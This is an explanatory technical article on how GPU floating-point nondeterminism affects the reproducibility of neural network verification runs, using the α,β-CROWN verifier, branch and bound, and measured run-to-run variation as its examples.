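# GPU nondeterminism and the reproducibility of neural network verification runs

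## What a GPU verifier computes and what counts as the same result

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as its designers require on every input in a given set. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. The fastest verifiers run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of arithmetic operations at once. On a GPU, two runs of the same verifier on the same problem can differ in the numbers they compute, the path of their search and sometimes the final answer. How much this complicates the use of a proof as safety evidence depends on what the verifier computes and what a repeated run must have in common with the original.

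α,β-CROWN, a GPU verifier from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won both tracks of the field's annual contest, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### The query and its three verdicts

A verifier receives a query, which consists of one network, one property and one time limit. For example, the network might take an image of a handwritten digit and score each of the ten digits, with the highest-scoring digit as its answer. If the network correctly classifies an image x₀ as a 7, then in a robustness query the verifier tries to determine whether the answer stays 7 when each pixel may change by up to a radius ε, say 0.01. The permitted images form a box around x₀, and there are far too many to test one by one.

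For each wrong digit, the verifier examines a margin, which is the score for 7 minus the score for that digit. Let f(x) be the margin over the digit 1. If f(x) > 0 for every image x in the box, no permitted change can make the network score 1 above 7. Checking all nine margins this way answers the query.

The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means it proved the property, and "violated" means it found a counterexample, here an image inside the box that the network misclassifies. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the manual page for a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, includes an example run that produced all three. On 20 digit images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.01 in either direction, the verifier proved 4 robust, found counterexamples for 13 and returned "unknown" for 3. The run used only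 the quick part of the method, without the search that normally follows, so more computation might well have resolved those 3.

Competitions use the terms "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and "sat" instead, because their specification files describe a counterexample. "Unsat" means that no counterexample exists and the property holds, while "sat" means that the verifier has found one. In VNN-COMP, a correct answer of either kind scores ten points, a wrong one loses 150, and an unknown or a timeout scores zero.

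### Bounds, and why every permitted α is safe

Finding the exact minimum of f over the box is NP-complete for the common ReLU networks, so the computing time can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. α,β-CROWN starts with a lower bound, which is easier to compute and is a number that f provably cannot go below anywhere in the box. A bound above zero proves the property, but one below zero leaves the question open because the bound may be too loose.

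The difficulty lies in the neurons. Each one forms a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it, often the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Weighted sums are linear, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to write down. The ReLU has a kink at zero. Suppose the verifier has already established that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output equals z, and if u is at most 0, the output is zero; both cases are linear. An unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, is the hard case. There α,β-CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

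αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The lower line never rises above the ReLU, since αz is at most z when z is positive, because α is at most 1, and at most 0 when z is negative, because α is at least 0. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, from height 0 at z = l to height u at z = u. The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line.

Bound propagation applies these lines from the output back to the input. The margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. The verifier substitutes the lower line for each unstable neuron with a positive weight and the upper line for each one with a negative weight, which leaves a linear function of the layer before. It repeats this step until it reaches the pixels. The result is an inequality f(x) ≥ a·x + c, valid for the whole box, with one coefficient in a for each pixel. The bound is the smallest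 value of the right-hand side over the box, a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). The same procedure, started from an inner neuron instead of the output, gives that neuron's limits l and u. auto_LiRPA, the software library that α,β-CROWN is built on, automates all this for general networks. The pass is fast. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, put its running time close to that of an ordinary backward pass, which computes a network's gradients in training.

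Every substitution replaces a term with something no larger, so the result is a valid lower bound whatever the values of α. Only its quality changes. An invented margin with a single neuron shows this. Let z range from −1 to 2 and let f = max(0, z) − 0.5z + 0.2. The true minimum is 0.2, at z = 0. With the lower line in place of the ReLU, the bound is the minimum of (α − 0.5)z + 0.2 over the same range:

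| α | Lower bound on f | Proves f > 0? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | no |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | yes |
| 1 | −0.3 | no |

None of the five bounds exceeds 0.2, so none of them is wrong. Any α strictly between 0.4 and 0.7 gives a proof.

A real network has one or more such parameters for every unstable neuron, and the verifier has to search for good values. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proposed searching by gradient steps on the GPU, and observed that the free values of α "do not affect correctness of the bounds". By default α,β-CROWN takes up to 100 such steps before any splitting, according to MathWorks, and may stop sooner if the bound no longer improves. In exact arithmetic, two runs that end with slightly different α both produce valid bounds, but one run may prove the property while the other does not. In the example, α = 0.41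 gives a bound of 0.02 and a proof, while α = 0.39 gives −0.02 and no proof.

### Splitting the problem

When the best bound the verifier can find is still below zero, it uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the query into two subproblems, one for inputs with z ≥ 0 and one for inputs with z < 0. Within each subproblem, that neuron is linear and needs no enclosing lines, so the bounds tend to tighten.

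The β in the name is a coefficient that tightens the bound after a split. In the invented margin, f equals 0.5z + 0.2 in the half with z ≥ 0, so it is never below 0.2 there. But bound propagation takes its final minimum over the original box, where z still goes down to −1, and so returns −0.3. To correct this, the verifier subtracts βz, with β at least 0, before taking the minimum. Since βz is never negative in this half, f − βz never exceeds f, and any lower bound on f − βz is also a lower bound on f. With β = 0.5 the z terms cancel and the bound rises to 0.2. With β = 2 the bound drops to −2.8, which is still valid but too loose to be useful. For the half with z < 0, the verifier adds βz instead, by the same reasoning.

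This is the Lagrange multiplier of optimisation theory, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Beta-CROWN* how to carry one multiplier per split neuron through the whole backward pass. They point out that any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the search for good values does not converge. The same holds when the verifier tunes the inner limits l and u together with the final bound, although that problem has many local optima and the verifier may well miss the best one.

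The loop itself is short:

1. Take a batch of unproved subproblems from a list.
2. Choose an unstable neuron in each and split on it.
3. Compute lower bounds for all the new subproblems, adjusting α and β for a limited number of steps (50 by default).
4. Discard every subproblem with a bound above zero and return the others to the list.

The verifier returns "verified" if the list of subproblems is empty, "violated" if it finds a counterexample in any subproblem, and "unknown" if it reaches the time limit first. The subproblems form a search tree, and the property holds only if it holds on every leaf. For networks with few inputs, such as controllers, the verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN usually first attacks the network with a gradient search for a counterexample, then tries a single round of bounds, and splits only if both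 fail.

Given unlimited time, the loop always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, because the network is linear on each piece once the loop has split every unstable neuron. With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ pieces, so the choice of which neuron to split next strongly affects the running time. The verifier scores each candidate by an estimate of how much splitting it would raise the bound, then splits the one with the highest score.

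Verifiers use GPUs because the subproblems are independent and the bounding step is mostly matrix arithmetic. Older verifiers passed each subproblem to a linear programming solver, which gives tight bounds but is hard to run in parallel. Wang and colleagues compared one of these, BaBSR, with their own method on 100 properties of a small image classifier, using the same scoring rule for both. BaBSR averaged about 1,020 branches in 2,368 seconds, while their method averaged about 509,600 in 226 seconds. The comparison is rough because the BaBSR figures come from its developers' own tests, but the newer method processed over a thousand times as many branches per second. Batch sizes vary widely. The default in the MATLAB interface is 64, while Li and colleagues mention tens of thousands of subproblems at once.

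### Rounding

The arguments so far treat weights, bounds and parameters as real numbers. A computer stores them as floating-point numbers, each made of a sign, an exponent and a fraction with a fixed number of binary digits (23 in single precision, 52 in double). α,β-CROWN can run in either. Most real numbers do not fit this format, so the computer must round them, normally to the nearest number it can store. NVIDIA's white paper on floating point gives the example of 2/3, whose binary expansion never ends. The IEEE 754 standard fixes the rounding of each basic operation, so one addition gives the same bits on every machine that follows the standard. It does not fix how a program arranges many operations, and the order in which a program adds up a long sum can change the total. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, while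 subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" for a false property. Because of rounding, a property can be true of the network as a mathematical function in exact arithmetic but false of the program that runs on particular hardware and rounds at every step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers target the exact function, and that a bound can hold for that function but not for the deployed network. The guarantee that every permitted α and β is safe also assumes exact arithmetic. A verifier that rounds when computing its bounds has this guarantee only if it also accounts for its own rounding errors.

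### Four things a repeated run might reproduce

In aviation, a certification authority might want to repeat a verification run. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* checks networks that issue steering advice to keep aircraft from colliding. One of the properties is that the network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. An authority deciding whether to rely on a "verified" result for such a property did not watch the original run, so repeating it is the most direct way to learn whether the result follows from the stated network, software and settings.

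The strictest comparison requires every number in the repeated run to match the original bit for bit. A computation has run-to-run determinism if it meets this standard when repeated on the same GPU with the same software and the same launch configuration (the way a program divides its work among threads). GPU-to-GPU determinism requires identical bits on different GPU models. α,β-CROWN has a deterministic mode, off by default, which MathWorks describes as slower but more reproducible.

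A more lenient comparison accepts bounds that agree up to a tolerance, say 0.0001. This is harmless for bounds of 0.2 and 0.20001, since both are proofs. But bounds of 0.00004 and −0.00003 also agree within the tolerance, and only the positive one is a proof. The organisers of VNN-COMP had a similar problem in earlier years, when they accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. For 2026 the organisers re-evaluated every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment on a CPU. The input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output satisfied it only to within 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not be used against a rival that had answered "unsat".

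Two runs could also count as the same if they build the same search tree, with the same subproblems split on the same neurons. Bounds that agree to many digits do not guarantee this, since two neurons with nearly equal scores can swap ranks. A sound verdict does not require it either. Wang and colleagues also ran their bounding method on the same 100 properties with a different scoring rule, and the average tree shrank from about 509,600 branches to 208,000. The two versions timed out on 6 and 3 properties, so at least 91 properties received an answer from both, despite the difference in average tree size.

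Verdict reproducibility requires only that the answer be the same. MathWorks applies this standard when it notes that α,β-CROWN's result for the "clear of conflict" property agrees with the result of a separate verification example. If one run returns "verified" and another returns "unknown", the answers don't contradict each other, and the second run may only have needed more time. If one returns "verified" and another returns "violated", at least one answer must be false, unless the proof concerns the network in exact arithmetic and the counterexample appears only in the network as deployed.

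## Why a parallel sum rounds differently from run to run

Each lower bound in α,β-CROWN comes from long sums of floating-point numbers. Floating-point addition is not associative because it rounds after every step, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). If a GPU groups the same terms differently in two runs, it can return two different totals.

Rounding in a sum of just four single-precision terms can turn a proof into a failure. Take 1, 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁴ and −1, whose exact sum is 2⁻²³, or about 0.00000012. Single-precision numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, so 1 + 2⁻²⁴ falls exactly halfway between 1 and the next number up. The usual IEEE 754 rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, so 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1.

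| Step | Left to right | Small terms first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1 | 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻²³ |
| 2 | 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1 | 2⁻²³ + 1 = 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | (1 + 2⁻²³) − 1 = 2⁻²³ |
| Lower bound above zero? | no | yes |

These terms can be added one at a time in twelve distinct orders. Eight of them give the exact sum, two give 0, and two give 2⁻²⁴, which is half the exact sum but still passes the test. In this example, rounding can only make the verifier miss a proof. With other terms, rounding can push the total above its exact value, which endangers soundness.

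### Atomic additions and fixed trees

A GPU runs a program, called a kernel, as thousands of threads that carry out the same instructions on different data. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. Several warps make up a block, whose threads share a small, fast memory and can wait for one another. A reduction, which combines many numbers into one, uses all of these levels.

Consider a sum of 4,194,304 numbers on 512 blocks of 512 threads each. NVIDIA arranges such a reduction in four stages in CUB, its library of parallel routines:

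1. Each thread adds its own 16 numbers.
2. The 32 threads of a warp exchange their totals directly and add them in pairs, so that five rounds leave one total per warp.
3. The 16 warps of a block combine their totals through the block's shared memory.
4. A second kernel adds the 512 block totals.

In a fixed tree, the program determines which numbers are added together, regardless of how fast each thread runs. The last stage, which combines the blocks' partial sums, is harder. As Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility*, the blocks of a single kernel have no common barrier at which to wait for each other. Running this stage in a second kernel solves the problem because the second kernel starts only after the first has finished.

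The alternative is atomic addition, which reads a number from memory, adds to it and writes it back as one indivisible step, so two threads cannot overwrite each other's work. Each block adds its total to a shared running sum as soon as that total is ready, and one kernel is enough. Every total is added exactly once, but in order of arrival. That order depends on how the GPU schedules the blocks and how long each thread waits for its data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) points out that this wait varies with the data's physical location in memory. The program does not control the wait, so the next run may add the same totals in a different order.

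Atomic operations don't make a sum vary from run to run if they are used only for counting. One of the fixed-order sums that Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested uses an atomic counter to track how many blocks have finished, and the last block to finish adds up all the stored totals in a set order. The counter is an integer, and integer addition gives the same result in any order.

CUB uses the fixed tree by default, so its parallel sums give the same result on every run. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) therefore overstates the problem when it says that parallel execution always makes results nondeterministic. A fixed tree makes a sum repeatable but doesn't remove rounding error. If it pairs the first of the four terms above with the third and the second with the fourth, the pairs round to 1 and −(1 − 2⁻²⁴), and the total is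 2⁻²⁴ on every run.

### How much repeated runs differ

Shanmugavelu and colleagues wrote several versions of a parallel sum, some with a fixed order and some with atomics. They generated 100 arrays of a million double-precision numbers between 0 and 10, summed each array 10,000 times with atomic additions of the block totals, and compared each result with the sum from a fixed tree. The relative differences followed a bell curve whose centre and width depended on the data and the GPU. When every element was added atomically, the curve was no longer bell-shaped, so the variation cannot safely be assumed to be Gaussian in general. Atomics offered little speed advantage. The fixed tree took 0.2% longer on one NVIDIA GPU and 7.8% longer on a newer one, while on an AMD GPU a fixed-order version was the fastest.

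The differences are small in double precision. When the same team shuffled a million normally distributed numbers before adding them, the total changed by a few times 10⁻¹³. Single precision rounds about 540 million times more coarsely. If the differences grow in proportion, they reach roughly 0.0001, which is enough to matter for a bound close to zero.

In the second part of the study, the researchers tested PyTorch, the deep learning library that auto_LiRPA uses. They ran the operations that PyTorch's documentation lists as nondeterministic up to 10,000 times on an H100 GPU, with many different sizes and settings, and the results of nine varied from run to run. The figures below are average relative differences per output element, in millionths, at the settings with the least and the most variation.

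| Operation | What it does | Least | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvTranspose1d | transposed convolution of a sequence | 0.15 | 2.36 |
| ConvTranspose2d | transposed convolution of an image | 0.13 | 4.52 |
| ConvTranspose3d | transposed convolution of a volume | 0 | 1.34 |
| cumsum | running total | 0 | 0.52 |
| index_add | adds values at listed positions | 0 | 5.03 |
| index_copy | copies values to listed positions | 0.04 | 2.08 |
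| index_put | writes values at listed positions | 0 | 1.68 |
| scatter | spreads values over listed positions | 0 | 3.82 |
| scatter_reduce | combines values at listed positions | 0 | 3.35 |

Larger inputs varied more, since they give threads more chances to change places. One- and two-dimensional transposed convolutions varied at every setting tested.

Differences of a few millionths can spread through a whole computation. In one experiment, researchers trained a small graph neural network 1,000 times, with ten passes over the data in each run and index_add as the only nondeterministic operation. No two runs ended with the same weights, although all reached a similar training loss. When the researchers kept the trained model fixed and allowed nondeterminism only during inference, about 12% of the output numbers differed from the reference run.

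CPUs have the same problem in a milder form. In ten trials of an ordinary parallel sum on a CPU, Shanmugavelu and colleagues got five different totals, all agreeing to about 15 digits. Intel's CPU mathematics library gives bitwise identical results only if the program, the instruction set and the number of threads stay the same, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

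### Other changes on a single machine

A second run on the same GPU can also round differently for reasons other than atomics. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on GPU kernels written by language models, distinguishes atomics from changes in batch size, hardware or software. It describes unordered atomics as uncommon during inference with current language models. The other causes therefore account for much of the variation that users of those models see.

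One cause is automatic kernel selection. A library has many kernels for the same matrix product or convolution, and each adds the terms in its own order. Some software chooses a kernel by a fixed rule, which gives the same one every time on a given machine. Other software times several kernels and uses the fastest. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), an optional feature of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural network operations, does this for convolutions, and timing noise can change the choice in a later run on the same machine. The choice doesn't change within a run.

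Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often a search for the fastest kernel changes its result. They timed the same candidate kernels for nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU selected a different kernel for one shape, because two kernels were almost equally fast. The search selected the same kernel on all three GPU models tested for only three of the nine shapes.

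Changing the batch size has a similar effect, even when every kernel is deterministic. When a GPU multiplies a large batch of vectors by a weight matrix, there are enough outputs to occupy all the processors, so a single block can compute each output's whole sum. With a batch of one, using one block per output would leave most of the GPU idle, so the library may split each sum into segments, assign them to different blocks and combine the partial results. *CoRun* (2026) attributes changes in a row's sum across batch sizes to this splitting, known as split-K, and to batch-dependent tiling. If the kernel also combines the segments with atomic additions, as classic split-K does, the result can vary even at a fixed batch size.

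Cooper and colleagues compared the first row of a batch with the same row computed alone, both in single precision. With cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix library, the row's bits changed at every batch size they tested from 2 upwards on an A100 and an H100, and at all but the smallest sizes on an L40S. A verifier batches subproblems, so the last digits of one subproblem's bound can depend on how many unrelated subproblems the verifier processes with it. A repeated run reproduces those digits only if it forms the same batches, and a different batch setting can change them even without atomics.

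Memory layout can also affect rounding. *Verde* (2025) notes that storing the same array with a different spacing between its elements can change the order of operations on one device. NVIDIA similarly warns that changing the row spacing or number of threads in its basic matrix routines may change the bits of the result. The spacing and number of threads stay the same if the user runs the identical program on identical input.

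Some differences that look like rounding have other causes. Random starting points differ unless the user fixes the seed, and a program that reads memory it never filled can get different values on each run. Cooper and colleagues found a less obvious case in a language model whose standard prompt included the current date. Tests that ran past midnight compared different inputs, and for that reason alone, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs.

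### Changes between machines

Reduced precision, fused instructions and GPU design normally stay constant between runs on the same machine. They become a problem when someone repeats the run on different hardware or with different software settings.

TF32 is a number format for tensor cores, the matrix units in recent NVIDIA GPUs. It stores 10 binary digits of the fraction, where single precision stores 23, so it rounds the inputs of a product 8,192 times more coarsely. Cooper and colleagues warn that modern GPUs typically use TF32 for nominally single-precision matrix products unless the software turns it off. The same code can therefore run at very different precision on two machines.

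A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end, while separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With a = b = 1 + 2⁻¹² and c = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹), the fused instruction returns 2⁻²⁴ and the separate ones return 0 in single precision. IEEE 754 fully specifies the fused instruction, so the same operands give the same bits on every GPU that follows the standard. Differences arise when the compiler uses the fused instruction in one build of a program but not in another.

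GPU generations have different numbers of processors and different cache sizes, so libraries divide the work differently and add numbers in a different order, which the user cannot fully control. Tensor cores also add products by internal rules that NVIDIA does not publish and that change between generations. NVIDIA promises bit-identical cuBLAS results from run to run only when the software version, GPU architecture and number of processors stay the same, according to documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*.

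Cooper and colleagues tested seven single-precision matrix products, with identical input bits, on the A100, L40S and H100. With cuBLAS, the A100 and L40S gave different results for all seven. Whenever two GPUs gave different results, between 88% and 99% of the output numbers differed. The largest differences were between 0.3 and 4.9 millionths of the output's scale. When the team replaced cuBLAS with kernels that avoid tensor cores and add in a fixed order, all seven products matched bit for bit on all three GPUs. This is good evidence that the order of addition and the tensor cores caused the differences.

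A setting that makes results repeatable on one GPU may not carry over to another. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three older NVIDIA GPUs with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings, and the results still differed. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that ONNX, the standard format for networks given to verifiers, does not specify the order of operations. The software that runs an ONNX file may also merge neighbouring layers or switch between convolution algorithms.

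### The operations in bound propagation

These measurements come from isolated operations, language models and a graph network, not from verifiers. But α,β-CROWN uses many of the same operations, and the documentation shows which of them can vary between runs on one GPU.

| Operation | Use in the verifier | Same bits on every run by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | carries coefficients back through a fully connected layer | yes, with an exception for some cuBLAS settings |
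| Plain sum | gives the minimum over the input box | yes |
| Transposed convolution | carries coefficients back through a convolutional layer | no |
| Ordinary convolution | runs the network forwards; appears in the gradients for α and β | usually, but without a promise from PyTorch |
| Gradient of a lookup by index | tunes α or β values that the program looks up by position | no |

"Yes" applies when the shapes, kernels and software stay the same. For matrix products, *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) also describes a given kernel as deterministic and attributes the variation to the choice of kernel. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* gives an exception for CUDA 10.2 or later, where a handful of operations are nondeterministic unless the user fixes the working memory that cuBLAS uses. PyTorch's list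 of nondeterministic operations does not include plain sums.

Transposed convolution is the clearest risk. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over an image, and each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid. Bound propagation reverses this with a transposed convolution, which spreads each output's coefficient over the pixels that contributed to it. Because neighbouring windows overlap, many contributions are added to the same pixel. oneAPI's *ConvTranspose 1* states that this is the same computation as the gradient of a convolution with respect to its input. NVIDIA's *Odds and Ends* lists one of cuDNN's algorithms for that gradient among the routines that use atomics and may give different results from run to run. Most other cuDNN routines give bitwise identical results on the same GPU architecture. Whether a bound varies therefore depends on the algorithm selected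 for that layer's shape, but the tests on the H100 show that variation is common in practice.

The verifier's settings also matter. MathWorks lists two methods for carrying bounds through convolutions, a fast default called "patches" and a slower one called "matrix" that supports more architectures. They organise the arithmetic differently, so a repeated run should use the same method as the original.

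The sources do not quite agree on ordinary convolutions. PyTorch lists them as normally nondeterministic, but NVIDIA's examples of convolution routines that use atomics all compute gradients, and ordinary convolutions are not among the nine operations that varied in the 2024 tests. The sources may differ because PyTorch's label also covers the gradients.

Tuning α and β requires gradients of the bound. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library by default sums the bounds of all subproblems in the batch before differentiating. Rounding in that sum doesn't affect the gradients, because the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is always 1. The verifier also doesn't change the network's weights, so it doesn't need the weight gradients of convolutions, which two more cuDNN algorithms compute using atomics. The remaining work is mostly matrix products and ordinary convolutions,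 because differentiating a transposed convolution with respect to its input gives an ordinary convolution.

Lookups by index, however, can make the gradient nondeterministic. For example, a program that keeps β only for the neurons it has split has to match a short list of values to positions in a large layer. Reading a value from a position is deterministic, but the gradient reverses the direction and may have to add several contributions at one position, which a GPU often does atomically. PyTorch lists the gradients of its two main lookup operations, gather and index_select, as normally nondeterministic. The search for counterexamples before the bounding starts can also be nondeterministic, because it follows the gradient with respect to the input image and so runs each convolution in reverse.

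The type of network affects how much two runs can differ. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have only fully connected layers, so on one machine with the same batches and kernels, gradients of lookups are the most likely source of variation. A convolutional image classifier adds another source, transposed convolutions, which affect the bound directly even when α and β are identical in both runs.

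## How small numerical differences change the branch-and-bound search

A rounding difference of one part in a million can have a large effect when the verifier uses the affected number to choose between alternatives, because it can reverse a close choice. α,β-CROWN makes such choices whenever it tunes α and β or picks a neuron to split. The same difference does not affect whether a bound of 0.2 is above zero.

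### From a gradient to a bound

In each round of branch and bound, α,β-CROWN adjusts α and β for up to 50 steps by default. auto_LiRPA computes the gradient of the bound and by default passes it to Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The length of Adam's first step therefore hardly depends on the gradient's size, and its direction depends only on the gradient's sign. MathWorks gives default step lengths of 0.01 for α and 0.05 for β during branch and bound, with a decay factor of 0.98 per step.

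The invented margin from the explanation of α, f = max(0, z) − 0.5z + 0.2 with z between −1 and 2, shows how a rounding error can grow. Its lower bound is 2α − 0.8 when α is below 0.5 and 0.7 − α when α is above 0.5. The bound is highest at α = 0.5, where its slope jumps from 2 to −1. If rounding leaves one run just below 0.5 and another just above it, about 0.0000001 apart, Adam's first step moves the first run up to 0.51 and the second down to 0.49. Their bounds become 0.19 and 0.18. If the constant term were 0.015 instead of 0.2, the bounds would be 0.005 and −0.005, and only the first run would have a proof at that step.

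Later steps usually close most of this gap. Wang and colleagues point out that with the inner limits l and u fixed, the bound is a concave function of β, so both runs move towards the same maximum value. The verifier also keeps the best bound it finds in the second half of the steps, so a bad step near the end doesn't worsen the result. But 50 steps may not be enough to converge. The step length for α is still about 0.004 at the end, and the verifier may stop sooner if 10 steps bring no improvement, a test whose outcome rounding can also change. If the verifier tunes l and u as well, the problem is no longer concave and two runs can settle on different local maxima.

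### From a score to a different tree

The verifier next chooses a neuron to split in each open subproblem. The default rule, kfsb, is a variant of filtered smart branching. It first ranks all the unstable neurons using an estimate that is quick to compute. For the top few neurons, three by default, the verifier then computes bounds for the two halves that each split would create. Each candidate's score is the lower of its two bounds, and the verifier splits on the candidate with the highest score.

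Rounding can change the outcome at either stage. It can swap the third and fourth neurons in the first ranking, which changes the shortlist, or swap the two best candidates on the shortlist. In the invented example below, two runs of the same query differ only in the last digit of one score.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of neuron A | −0.2000000 | −0.2000002 |
| Score of neuron B | −0.2000001 | −0.2000001 |
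| Score of neuron C | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| First split | A | B |
| Still open afterwards | the half with A < 0 | both halves |
| Later splits | B | A in one half; C and then A twice in the other |
| Total splits | 2 | 5 |
| Subproblems bounded, with the original | 5 | 11 |

A and B have almost equal scores, but A is the better split. Splitting on A gives bounds of 0.1 and −0.2, so one half is finished at once. Splitting on B gives −0.15 and −0.2, so both halves stay open. The score ignores this difference because it uses only the lower of the two bounds from each split. Run 2 then loses more time in the half with B ≥ 0, where A comes fourth in the quick estimate and misses the shortlist. The verifier splits on C first and then has to split on A in both resulting parts.

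The change in A's score is one part in a million, which is within the range that Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured for single GPU operations. Once the first split differs, the runs work on different subproblems, and their later choices differ for reasons unrelated to rounding. After the first split, run 1 has one open subproblem and run 2 has two, so they also send batches of different sizes to the GPU, which can change the last digits of every bound in the batch. This effect lasts until both runs have enough open subproblems to fill their batches of 64.

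### Why both trees prove the property

In exact arithmetic, the larger tree takes more computation but proves the same result. Every input falls into one half of each split, so the leaves cover the whole box whichever neurons the verifier splits on. Run 1 ends with three leaves and run 2 with six, but both have a valid lower bound above zero on every leaf, so f is above zero everywhere in the box.

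A larger tree does not always take much longer to search. Wang and colleagues compared their two branching rules on a deep image classifier, and both versions finished every property. One rule averaged 205 branches and 6.1 seconds, and the other averaged 41 branches and 5.7 seconds. On harder queries, the extra branches can use up the time limit, and the verifier then returns "unknown".

### Variation that does not come from rounding

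By default, the initial search for counterexamples makes 64 random restarts of 100 gradient steps each and stops as soon as one attempt succeeds. If the property is false, the starting points can determine whether this search finds a counterexample immediately or the program has to continue to branch and bound. A fixed seed makes the program draw the same starting points each time, but it does not control the rounding in the gradient steps that follow.

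A search can also depend on timing. Some programs divide a search tree among parallel workers, and one worker's result may decide what another does next. The tree then depends on which worker finishes first, unless the program processes the results in a fixed order. α,β-CROWN's main loop largely avoids this because it bounds a whole batch before it chooses the next splits. But for smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming, a general optimisation method described below, and Ladner and colleagues note that some benchmarks require Gurobi, a commercial solver for such problems. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues on small fully connected networks, integer programming used 80% of the time allowed to tighten some of the inner limits l and u before branching began. A busier machine may tighten fewer of them in that time, so branch and bound would start from looser limits.

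The amount of free GPU memory can have a similar effect. A program that sizes its batches to fit that memory can form different batches when another job is using the same GPU, though α,β-CROWN's default batch size is fixed.

| Source of variation | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting points | yes, with the same software | the seed |
| Order of additions on the GPU | no | algorithms with a fixed order |
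| Order in which workers finish | no | taking up results in a fixed order |
| Batches fitted to free memory | no | a fixed batch size |
| Stages limited by the clock | no | limits that count steps |

### Speedup anomalies

The number of subproblems that a search handles at once can change the total amount of work, even if every calculation is exact. Lai and Sahni, in *Anomalies In Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (1984), studied this for optimisation problems, where the aim is to find the best solution. Their parallel search expands the most promising subproblems in each iteration, one per processor. They proved that doubling the number of processors does not always halve the number of iterations, even roughly, and can increase it. For any factor k, they constructed a problem on which a larger number of processors needs more than k times as many iterations as a smaller number. They also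 constructed problems on which adding processors reduces the number of iterations by a much larger factor than the increase in processors.

When many subproblems have the same bound, adding processors can slow the search down or speed it up by more than the increase in processors. An extra processor may explore a subproblem that a search with fewer processors would have left for later. The descendants of that subproblem may have equally good bounds and occupy all the processors, which delays the solution, or they may contain a good solution that lets the search discard many other subproblems early. If only optimal solutions can have a bound equal to the optimum, a parallel search never needs more iterations than a sequential one, and n processors are at most n times as fast, but going from two processors to three can still add iterations.

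To find out how common this is, Lai and Sahni simulated searches with up to several hundred processors. They saw no anomalies in 100 small knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable objects that fit a weight limit) or in 45 travelling-salesman problems. Among 60 larger knapsack problems, six were anomalous. The most extreme one gave these results:

| Processors | Iterations | Subproblems expanded, at most |
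|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,510 | 7,510 |
| 2 | 513 | 1,026 |
| 4 | 3,346 | 13,384 |
| 8 | 1,174 | 9,392 |
| 16 | 527 | 8,432 |
| 32 | 552 | 17,664 |

Adding a second processor made this search almost 15 times as fast, but adding two more then made it over six times slower. In *How to Cope with Anomalies in Parallel Approximate Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, Li and Wah (1984) likewise found that anomalies are infrequent when the search looks for an optimal solution but frequent when an approximate one is enough.

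A verifier discards a subproblem when its bound is above zero, regardless of what the search has found so far. If the property is true, the verifier has to split every other subproblem, in whatever order it reaches them. As long as each bound and each split depend only on the subproblem itself, a batch of 1 and a batch of 64 produce the same search tree.

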